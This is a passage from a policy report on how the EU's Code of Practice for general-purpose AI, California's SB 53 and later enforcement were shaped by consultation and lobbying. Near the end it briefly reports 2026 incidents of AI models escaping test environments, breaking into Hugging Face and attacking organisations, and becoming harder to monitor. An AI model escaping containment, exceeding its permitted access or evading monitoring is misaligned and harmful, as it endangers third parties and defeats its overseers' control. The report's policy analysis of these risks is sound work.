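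The legal argument for the move has some force. A small, old model that screens job applications can reject women at a higher rate than men, so it is hard to call discrimination a risk "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this a narrow interpretation that requires a cause-and-effect link between high-impact capabilities and each risk. It noted that Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks these models pose. A recital cannot override the definition in the Act's main text, but it is the best evidence of what legislators thought the definition covered.

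Civil society groups also objected to leaving the assessment to the companies that build products on a model. The AI Act gives those companies duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, but legislators later postponed these rules until December 2027. For most of the time between the Code and that date, if a signatory decides that bias is not a systemic risk of its model, it leaves the question to firms whose own duties have not started.

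### What the final wording requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) did not restore discrimination to the list of risks that every provider must assess, so the companies' success on that point lasted. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the four "specified" risks that providers must always assess are weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

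But the optional list is gone too. According to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, signatories must compile a list of possible systemic risks from the types in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. They must also give particular attention to the four risks in Appendix 1.4. For each systemic risk they identify, they must write scenarios of how the harm could happen.

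Discrimination breaches a fundamental right, so a provider that follows the procedure must consider it when compiling the list. The third draft made the subject easier to skip. On the day of publication Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected to what it called a tightened duty of "open-ended risk identification", which suggests that it thought the duty would have some effect.

The duty is still weaker than including a risk among the four. A provider can list discrimination, conclude that it isn't specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, and stop there without developing scenarios or running tests. It can't do this for weapons or cyber offence, because the Code already classifies those risks as systemic.

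The final text restores some of what the third draft removed, but it is clearly weaker than the first two drafts. Rights groups probably helped bring about the restoration, since they had spent the spring asking for it, but the public record doesn't confirm this.

### External evaluation: who objected and what survived

Putting a risk on the list has little effect if only the company that built the model assesses it. External evaluation is meant to prevent this by having independent experts test the model or check the company's assessment. It was among the measures the largest companies resisted most openly.

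| Version | Before release | When a provider may do without it |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Sufficient independent expert testing, for example by the AI Office or third-party evaluators | Left as an open question |
| Second draft | Qualified external assessors carry out relevant parts of the assessment for some risks | The provider shows that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, and has the expertise to assess it; or it finds no qualified assessor |
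| Third draft | Still a requirement, which Microsoft asked the chairs to make optional | Critics called the role of external evaluations unclear |
| Final Code | Independent external evaluators test the model | The model is "similarly safe" to another; or the provider finds no qualified evaluator |

In the first draft, the chairs asked participants when independent assessment was appropriate, when it might be counterproductive, and who would count as an appropriate evaluator. In the second, they reported the answers and, unusually, showed which groups held which views. Providers said that the field of outside testing was too young for strict mandates, and that requiring it might be unnecessary and onerous and could become a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted sufficient, mandatory testing before release. Everyone wanted to know what made an assessor qualified.

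The chairs compromised by keeping the requirement but limiting it to cases where the model might add new risk or the company lacked expertise. They explained that the results would be due only when the company released the model, so no company would have to wait for permission, and that companies could disagree with an assessor if they said so in their report to the AI Office. They also set criteria for assessors, including independence, technical skill and information security. This is one of the clearest complete feedback loops in the process. In their note on the risk list in the same draft, the chairs gave much less detail and did not explain why they narrowed the entry on discrimination.

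The chairs reported that few respondents had objected to testing after release, so they made that part more specific in the second draft. They described a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish outside researchers who follow agreed rules, and suggested performance indicators such as giving assessors access within 30 days of a request and letting them publish 60 days after notifying the company. The chairs dropped all performance indicators, including these, from the third draft.

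Microsoft then tried to make external assessment voluntary. Its paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* gives three reasons: the Act does not prescribe a method and Recital 114 allows either internal or external testing, few outside experts can assess systemic risk in models, and nobody has yet settled how to judge whether their tests are valid. Under Microsoft's wording, the Code would have encouraged external assessment when a model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. The second draft had required external assessment if either of the first two conditions was met. A large developer with its own safety team would never have met the condition about expertise.

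The chairs refused. Appendix 3.5 of the final text, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, with the two exemptions in the table. The core of the duty is almost unchanged from the second draft. The main loss is that insufficient in-house expertise is no longer a separate ground for bringing in outside evaluators.

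How much the duty achieves depends on its exemptions. The exemption for "similarly safe" models lets a provider rely on an earlier assessment of a comparable model, which avoids repeating tests for minor updates. But, as with NIST's marginal-risk test, many small updates could add up to a model very different from the one that outsiders examined. The exemption for companies that cannot find an evaluator also reduces the demand that would help to end a shortage of evaluators.

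Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, was more pessimistic. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* (March 2025), he warned that the influence of large US companies could leave the Code merely legitimising what those companies already did. The final wording on external evaluation is evidence against the strongest version of that prediction, since Microsoft was still asking for the duty to become optional a month after the third draft appeared.

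### Industry and frontier risk

Nobody in the documented lobbying over the Code asked for weapons, cyber offence or loss of control to come off the list of risks. The companies' objections concerned broader or more social risks, and the strictness of the duties for all the risks. This fits poorly with the common picture of AI consultations, in which safety advocates ask for rules on catastrophic risk and companies try to remove them.

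Microsoft's paper shows this well. Besides making external assessment voluntary, the company wanted to:

- move harmful manipulation from the required list to a list of optional factors;
- drop the duty to track and report "near-misses", in which a serious incident almost happened;
- remove an assessment due four weeks after a provider notifies the AI Office of a new model;
- remove qualifications, such as a PhD, for members of internal testing teams;
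- test models for systemic risks only in languages that the provider claims to support.

Some of these requests seem reasonable. The four-week assessment would often have been due before the company had finished training the model, when it could say little about what the model could do. A rule that testers need doctorates might exclude some of the best security researchers. Other requests would have removed information that regulators need most, such as reports of near-misses. Serious accidents are rare, so aviation authorities learn a great deal from incidents in which nobody was hurt.

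In its request on manipulation, Microsoft used the same kind of argument that had already worked on discrimination. It said that manipulation was not specific to high-impact capabilities, depended on how someone deployed the model, and was hard to measure in the model alone. It added that Article 5 of the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. The chairs kept manipulation on the required list anyway.

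Treating the two differently is defensible. A more capable model is probably more persuasive but not obviously more biased, so manipulation fits the Act's definition better. The difference also shows that the companies did not get everything they asked for, since they won on one rights-related risk and lost on another. They also lost on making outside testing voluntary.

Microsoft also had more time to argue than other participants. According to an entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), the company's German subsidiary sent this paper to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025, nine days after the survey on the third draft had closed. It sent the ministry two more papers in June, when other participants could no longer comment in writing. The register files all three under the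 AI Act in general, so the June papers may have dealt with something else. Nemitz and Oueslati said the privileged access they complained of included exclusive sight of the latest version of the text.

Companies may have accepted duties on weapons and loss of control for several reasons. Several of the largest had already published policies on such dangers, so the list required little that was new. Nobody benefits commercially from a model that helps to build a biological weapon, whereas a finding of discrimination could put off customers in banking, recruitment and insurance. Saying that a product might be dangerously powerful may even help its reputation, though it would be hard to prove that this motivated anyone. Any of these reasons would explain why the companies tolerated frontier risks as a subject but disputed how they would have to prove that they had dealt with them.

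### Safety groups and rights groups

Groups campaigning on catastrophic risk and groups campaigning on rights both wanted a strict Code and criticised the companies' access, but they disagreed about which dangers deserved the most attention.

In its 2024 comments, CDT complained that the drafters were giving weight to "theoretical risks" because of their potentially catastrophic scope, and asked them to weigh probability and severity explicitly, based on evidence. Discrimination by automated systems has documented victims, whereas no AI system has ever caused a nuclear accident. On this view, making the speculative harms compulsory and the documented ones optional reverses the proper priorities. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that sat in three of the working groups, wrote that the third draft moved further from "transparency and protection of fundamental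 rights" (CAIDP).

Safety advocates reply that severity matters as much as frequency. They argue that regulators shouldn't wait for documented victims when a harm would kill many thousands of people and nobody could undo it. The second draft of the Code supports this reasoning by citing the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act on serious risks before the science is complete. Someone who accepts that argument can still agree with CDT about discrimination, because the required list could include more than four risks. The two causes competed mainly because the drafters were under pressure to keep that list short.

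Safety groups did not see it as a victory that the risks they worry about stayed in the Code. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech" in its effort to be business-friendly. Nemitz and Oueslati, who works for the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, wanted the Commission to stop judging the Code's success by the companies' signatures. They suggested that it could adopt the Code without the signatures, perhaps in a stricter version.

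They also predicted that a strict Code would outlast the complaints. Companies had said they could not handle requests to remove personal information from search results or meet lower emission limits for cars, and then did both. The comparison is partly fair, but those rules were binding, while a company that dislikes the Code can show in another way that it complies with the Act.

METR responded more practically, by writing an example of the framework a company might produce if it followed the third draft. METR said that this was not its idea of an ideal framework. A company can use the example straight away, and a regulator can compare it with what the company submits. It does not help with discrimination, though, because METR covered only the risks that the draft required.

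### California's report and SB 53

California reached frontier-risk rules by a different route. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. He asked three academics and policy experts to advise on what to do instead. Their group had about two dozen experts review a draft, then published it in March 2025 for the round of comments described earlier. Academia, industry and civil society were all well represented in that round.

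The feedback chapter in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts comments into requests for clarification, substantive criticism, and subjects outside the group's remit, then describes the changes section by section. The group left out commenters' names because the feedback form had promised privacy.

| Subject | What some respondents said | What changed in the final report |
|---|---|---|
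| Evidence of risk | The draft was behind current developments | New paragraphs on empirical evidence of frontier risks |
| Thresholds based on computing power | Opinions split between useful and nearly worthless | A stronger criticism of relying on computing power alone |
| Reporting of harmful incidents | Key terms lacked precise definitions | More emphasis on starting with a narrow definition |
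| Transparency | Disclosure should serve a purpose | Disclosure should be purposeful, actionable and focused on outcomes |
| Historical comparisons | AI companies cooperate more than tobacco and oil companies did | More discussion of incentives; the comparisons stayed |

This is a fuller account than the Code's participants got at the end of their process, but the chapter attributes the changes to "further review, feedback, and the rapid pace of change" together. The group could have added the evidence on frontier risks in response to a comment, or because new research came out in the three months between the versions. The table therefore matches comments to changes only by subject.

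The group also said openly that it disagreed with many of the criticisms it reported, which is good practice. But it gave few reasons for rejecting individual suggestions. A respondent who wanted a stricter rule on outside testing would learn that others had said the field was immature, but not why the group decided as it did.

The California report's remit kept frontier risk from having to compete with other concerns. The group read the governor's request as mainly about frontier models, and left out AI's effects on work and the environmental impact of data centres. It summarised respondents' comments on jobs, education and specific uses of AI under future directions. Rights-related risks lost their place during drafting in the EU, whereas California's remit excluded many of the equivalent concerns from the start.

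Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, three months after the final report. The report had declined to support or oppose any particular bill, but the law follows much of its advice. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can report them too. The report had recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow definition of what to report. The law also protects employee whistleblowers.

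SB 53 departs from the report in which developers it covers. The group had advised against using computing power alone, and cautioned against general measures of company size, because a small firm can build an influential model. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators probably preferred tests that companies can quickly apply to themselves. The law also leaves outside testing voluntary, and requires developers only to disclose how far they used third-party evaluators. The Code is stricter on this point but, unlike SB 53, is optional.

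Four of the Code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs also took part in the California report: Rishi Bommasani as a lead writer, Anka Reuel in the writing group, and Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung as reviewers of the draft. Similar ideas in the two texts, such as safe harbours for outside researchers, therefore do not show that two sets of commenters independently asked for the same thing. Frontier risk reached both texts largely because officials appointed people who already took it seriously, and the open comments then shaped the details.

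### Why open calls draw little evidence on frontier risk

Experts played such a large part because open consultations are bad at collecting evidence on this subject. There are several reasons, the most obvious being that developers hold the data. They run the tests on unreleased models, see what users ask for, and know when a safeguard has failed. The California group found no settled norms of transparency in the industry and described "systemic opacity" in key areas. An outsider commenting on whether a model can help with a cyberattack can usually test only the released version with its safeguards on, while the company knows what the model does without them.

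A call for comments does not oblige a company to share alarming test results on biological weapons. A company that volunteered them would strengthen the case for stricter rules on itself, and perhaps give a lawyer something to quote later. The ICO asked developers for evidence on safeguards, a far less sensitive subject, and got little that it could verify.

Microsoft argued against mandating external evaluation because there are few qualified assessors and no settled standards for their work. Both claims are fair, but assessors gain experience by examining models, and standards come from comparing their results, so the field will mature slowly if regulators wait for it to mature before requiring access. Respondents in California also raised the shortage of assessors and noted that one cause is evaluators' difficulty in getting access to models.

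The worst harms are also rare, or have not happened. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance of occurring each year, the probability of five years without one would be 0.99^5, or about 95%. Five quiet years are therefore almost no evidence that the yearly risk is zero rather than 1%, though a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would justify a good deal of regulation. Commenters who ask regulators to act only on observed harm will win this argument by default, because they can point to the record and their opponents have only models and analogies.

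The California group tried to deal with this by arguing that policymakers should also use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, where companies sometimes knew about dangers long before the public did. This is sensible, but it makes disagreements harder to settle, because two people can look at the same simulation and differ about whether it resembles the real world. CDT wants probability and severity weighed explicitly, but there is no agreed way to do that when the probability is unknown. Incidents in 2026 have begun to supply direct evidence on some of these risks, but both texts had to be written without it.

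A third cause is that few people feel personally affected by frontier risks. An illustrator knows that her pictures are in a training set, and creative industries sent the ICO more responses than any other sector. Someone turned down for a loan by a biased system may suspect it, and can join a group that represents people in the same position. Nobody knows who the victims of a future engineered pandemic would be. Everyone faces a small share of the risk, so hardly anyone has a strong personal reason to respond to a consultation. Officials also have no case histories to quote. A few specialist organisations speak for the potential victims, but they look like a minor interest when officials count responses by sector.

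Finally, some of the evidence should not be public. A detailed account of how a model helped testers with a pathogen would be useful to attackers as well as regulators. The second draft of the Code recognised that some assessments need information relevant to national security, which the provider may lack. Regulators can, and probably should, take such evidence privately from companies and government testers, but then other participants cannot check it. Secrecy also made the Code's copyright rules hard to judge. It is much better justified here, but the public has to trust those involved just as much.

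## Can consultation keep pace once rules are in force?

The chairs of the Code stopped taking written comments at the end of March 2025. That month, the best AI models had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. METR, the testing organisation that wrote the example safety framework, calls this task length a model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work with METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

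### How long a cycle takes

If the doubling time stays constant, the time horizon grows during a consultation of *m* months by a factor of

2^(m ÷ 3.6)

If the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). So when a regulator publishes the result of a year-long consultation, the latest models can handle tasks about ten times as long as the models it first asked about could.

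The table applies this to cycles described earlier. Its last column uses a slower doubling time of seven months, close to the long-run trend that one of the measure's main authors still defended in a January 2026 METR note.

| Process | Dates | Months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidelines on general-purpose models | April to July 2025 | 3 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
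| EDPB opinion on AI models | September to December 2024 | 3 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| CNIL's first how-to sheets | October 2023 to April 2024 | 6 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| The ICO's five papers and response | January to December 2024 | 11 | 8.3 times | 3.0 times |
| The Code | 30 July 2024 to 10 July 2025 | 11 | 8.3 times | 3.0 times |
| CNIL's second set of sheets | June 2024 to June 2025 | 12 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
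| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | July 2021 to January 2023 | 18 | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| EN 18286, from request to Official Journal | May 2023 to October 2026 | 41 | 2,700 times | 58 times |

These cycles ran at different times, when models were improving at different rates, so the growth columns show what a cycle of the same length would face now. The formula stops being useful in the last row, where a 2,700-fold rise from 27 hours would mean tasks that take one person about 36 years of full-time work. Nobody has tested anything like that, and the METR researcher called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught".

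The form of a consultation affects its length more than the type of institution does. The two quickest processes took about three months because officials wrote the text and outsiders had one event or one round of comments. The ICO, CNIL and the AI Office took about a year to run several rounds or publish a series of papers. The standards bodies spent more than three years on EN 18286 and did not show the public a draft until the last year. A regulator in a hurry will therefore be tempted to cut rounds, even though those rounds let people check how it understood their comments.

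Repeated drafts help consultation keep pace while the drafting lasts. The second draft of the Code came 35 days after the first, the third 82 days after the second, and the final text 121 days after the third, so participants were always commenting on a recent text. The difficulty begins after the final version, when models keep changing but the Code stays the same.

### What a tenfold rise means for risk

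A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks much faster. METR's estimate for any single model is rough. In March 2026 METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its confidence intervals often extended a factor of two in each direction. It estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The trend is more certain than any one model's score because a tenfold rise in a year is larger than the usual error.

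The same proportional rise in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Today's leading models are well past that range, so another tenfold rise would probably be a larger advance than some of the earlier ones.

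The measure also mostly covers software and research tasks. When METR applied the same method to tasks where a model has to look at a screen and operate a computer, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A regulator can learn something about cyberattacks and automated AI research from a long horizon on software, but very little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, which also takes laboratory skill.

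A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, such as running a company's payroll, but it can be enough for an attacker who can try again. If five attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason, but repeated tries still favour attackers.

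Models are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked some models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is a problem for regulators as well as for anyone hoping to automate research. The Code depends on good tests, which people still have to design at human speed.

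*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that popular charts exaggerate the pace of AI progress. Naam compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If work inside companies is the better guide, a year-long consultation falls behind by much less than a factor of ten. However, Naam tested extrapolations onto METR's scale, not METR's own measurements, and a messy office project may be harder for a model than a break-in with a clear goal.

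These figures describe a model's abilities. They don't show what it will try to do or whether its safeguards will hold, and risk also depends on who uses the model and how closely anyone watches it.

Rules also become outdated at different rates. A fixed number goes out of date quickly, as the AI Office's threshold of 10^23 operations probably will. So does a statement of fact, such as the ICO's view in January 2024 that most generative AI training needed large-scale scraping. A duty to assess a listed risk for each new model lasts longer, because the provider must reassess the risk each time. Loss of control was on the Code's list from the first draft to the last, so the drafters had already provided for that kind of incident when agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026.

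### Who keeps talking after adoption

The process that involved nearly 1,000 people ended with the final Code. In January 2026, the AI Office set up the Signatory Taskforce to discuss how companies should apply it. According to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026), the Office chairs the group, only signatories can join, and most have chosen to. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security.

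The Taskforce has to meet only once a year, but it had met four times by 17 July. It has discussed risk forecasts and manipulation, which Microsoft tried to move off the required list of risks during drafting. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the July meeting, at which the AI Office explained how providers could use real-world usage data to monitor models after release and assess systemic risk.

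The members also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks. These clauses let a company reconsider its own limits if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model, which is different from what NIST means by the term. The Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. How strictly the Office interprets "exceptional" could matter more to safety than many of the phrases that participants argued over in the drafts. Companies in the meeting could ask about this, but everyone else has only a short summary.

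Copyright raises the same problem. The Taskforce discussed the measure that requires providers to tell rightsholders about their web crawlers and how the crawlers respond to robots.txt. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* adds that providers must offer affected rightsholders automatic notices when that information changes. Rightsholders could comment on drafts of this measure but have no seats in the group that discusses how to carry it out.

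The members-only format has the same justification as the earlier provider workshops, that companies speak more openly without campaigners present. The Taskforce can also hear from third parties, and Werner notes that the Taskforce's input on guidance documents does not replace formal public consultation. But the Office and the companies discuss the problem before the public is consulted on guidance, much as the first provider workshop came before the first draft of the Code.

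Other people can take part through bodies that the AI Act created, or through open calls.

| Channel | Who may take part | What the public sees | Activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory Taskforce | Signatories that join; the AI Office chairs | Members, rules of procedure and high-level summaries, without commercial secrets | Four meetings by 17 July |
| Advisory Forum | Members from commercial and non-commercial organisations | Summaries of meetings and, under the Act, an annual report | Meetings on 19 June and 16 November |
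| Scientific Panel | Independent experts chosen by the Commission | Members' declarations of interest, which the Act requires | Joint discussions with the Forum and the AI Board |
| Open call on the fundamental rights template | Anyone | The draft and an explanatory notice | Open from 16 November to 15 January 2027 |

The Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, is the more balanced body, at least in its leadership. In November its members elected two co-chairs for two years, as the European Commission reports in *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents commercial ones. CDT had lost the argument over discrimination in the Code, and one of its staff can now raise it again from a formal position.

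But the Forum's agenda is broader than the Taskforce's. Members heard about enforcement, child protection, cybersecurity and recent AI capabilities, then split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. The Office's update also covered the automation of AI research, which had lost its own entry in the Code's list of risks two years earlier. With this much to cover in a day, members can tell the Office what worries them but have little time to argue over how a company should apply one measure.

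The Scientific Panel has fewer members but a stronger power under the AI Act. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. This lets independent experts start an inquiry between consultations, though the quality of their alert is limited by the information they have about the model.

The open call most resembles the consultations of 2024 and 2025. Before using certain high-risk systems, some organisations will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and the AI Office has drafted a template for them with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* gives the public 60 days to comment, more than twice as long as participants had for any draft of the Code. The Office also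 asked organisations to try the draft on one of their own systems, and said that if too many volunteered, it would choose a balanced mix of sizes, uses and member states. Legislators had postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027, which left time for this.

In the EU, signatories frequently discuss the frontier-risk measures, while the public gets a generous comment period on a form for users of high-risk systems. Each arrangement is reasonable by itself, but together they give the public the least say in the area where models change fastest.

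### How the Code will change

The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A review in July 2027 would come 24 months after publication. Over those 24 months, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold if it doubled every 3.6 months, and elevenfold even if it doubled every seven months. The Office can act sooner in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules, and may propose a streamlined procedure.

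The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry groups, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts to help draw up the Code. The Commission promises to share any updated text with signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it, but it makes no such promise to the others. The Office can still invite them to help revise the Code, but it doesn't have to.

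The arrangement also gives signatories some bargaining power, because they can withdraw at any time. An update that several large developers disliked could leave the Office with a stricter Code and fewer companies following it. The Office has some power too, as the Commission warns that companies outside the Code may get more requests for information and for access to test their models.

Officials can also clarify the Code without revising it. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis of the commitment on who manages systemic risk inside a company. Providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The analysis interprets this wording using ordinary legal methods and practice in other safety-critical industries,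 then gives companies priorities and a checklist.

This is far quicker than reopening the text, and much of it will help small providers as much as large ones. But a checklist can settle what a vague commitment requires without changing the words of the Code. Comparing drafts, the best way to see whether outsiders changed the Code, won't reveal such changes.

### The evidence the Commission asked for

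Open consultation had brought out little of what developers know about their own models. From 2 August 2026 the AI Office could demand this information. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, had found the Office "very cooperative" before then. The requests included questions about the general duties for all recipients and extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. The Office also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

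In *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Providers had argued during drafting about whether outside evaluation was practical, and the Office was now asking what they allowed. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, because many developers had published little or nothing about their training data.

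Companies must answer a formal request, which is its advantage over a call for evidence, where they can leave a question blank. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request that carries a fine for not replying, and it can also evaluate a model or order specific measures. It can fine companies up to 3% of annual turnover for breaking the rules. But outsiders can't read the replies, and they don't know exactly which companies got a request. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

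The safety incidents of 2026 gave the regulator a different kind of evidence. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 31 July senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). In September the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

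By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It had first reviewed documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's account of a Euronews report. A spokesperson said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A public call for comments would have done little to answer that last question, because only the developers can test it properly.

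The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research activities and both happened during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act reaches models that escape from a test environment. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Participants in the Code could not have settled this, however early they saw the problem, because the exemption is in the law and the Code can't amend it.

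By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations that month or in January.

Campaigners have shifted their focus from the text of the rules to their enforcement. Uuk reports an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. In November the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information about AI systems. These people may know things that no one would put in a consultation response.

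Independent testers can make some company evidence public, within limits that the company sets. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to judge how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the evidence, but they know what is missing, whereas participants in the Code learned less than that about the provider workshops.

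Newsroom America reports that METR thought AI might be making progress at Anthropic twice as fast. If that is right and other developers see similar gains, a doubling time measured in 2026 could be too long by the time the next consultation starts.

### Washington's quicker route

In the United States, the government acted on frontier models without consulting the public. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" through which officials could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls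 the result a licensing system in practice.

In 2024, the Commerce Department's NTIA consulted the public before advising the White House on open model weights. In 2026, the department imposed a far more drastic measure on a named company without outside consultation. The law allowed the government to skip consultation because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't bind the president, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from notice and comment.

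At the end of September, AI executives signed an accord to "self-police" development after a meeting at the White House, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The accord is "morally binding", so no court enforces it. As with the Taskforce, the government dealt directly with the companies, but the Taskforce at least works from a Code that the public had seen in three drafts.

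### Speed against accountability

A 14-day comment period is too slow for deciding whether to withdraw a model that is about to cause serious harm. The American measure took effect at once, and the models were available again within 19 days. About five months after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation.

Consultation did not cause that delay. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but under the Act the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It then had to send questions, wait for answers and decide whether research fell within the law. Skipping the three drafts of the Code would have changed none of this, and there would have been less agreement about what the Commission should expect from providers.

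The secrecy of the American approach would be a problem even if every decision were right. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Outsiders can't tell what danger officials saw in June, what had changed by July, or whether a rival's model would get the same treatment. Companies therefore have good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials, whatever the rules say. If officials made a mistake, other companies and independent researchers have little chance of noticing it.

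The EU has more of the public record that accountability needs, but not all of it. The public can read the Code and its drafts, but not the replies to the information requests, and it gets only summaries of the Taskforce's meetings. Secrecy is much easier to defend for information that would help attackers than for the AI Office's interpretation of a safety clause, which rival companies, researchers and the public all have an interest in knowing.

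If the Commission takes action against OpenAI or Anthropic, EU law will require it to give reasons, and the company will be able to challenge the decision in the EU courts. The public will not have commented on the decision beforehand, but people will be able to compare the Commission's reasons with a law that Parliament debated and a Code that went through three public drafts.

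## Which changes in design make consultation less one-sided?

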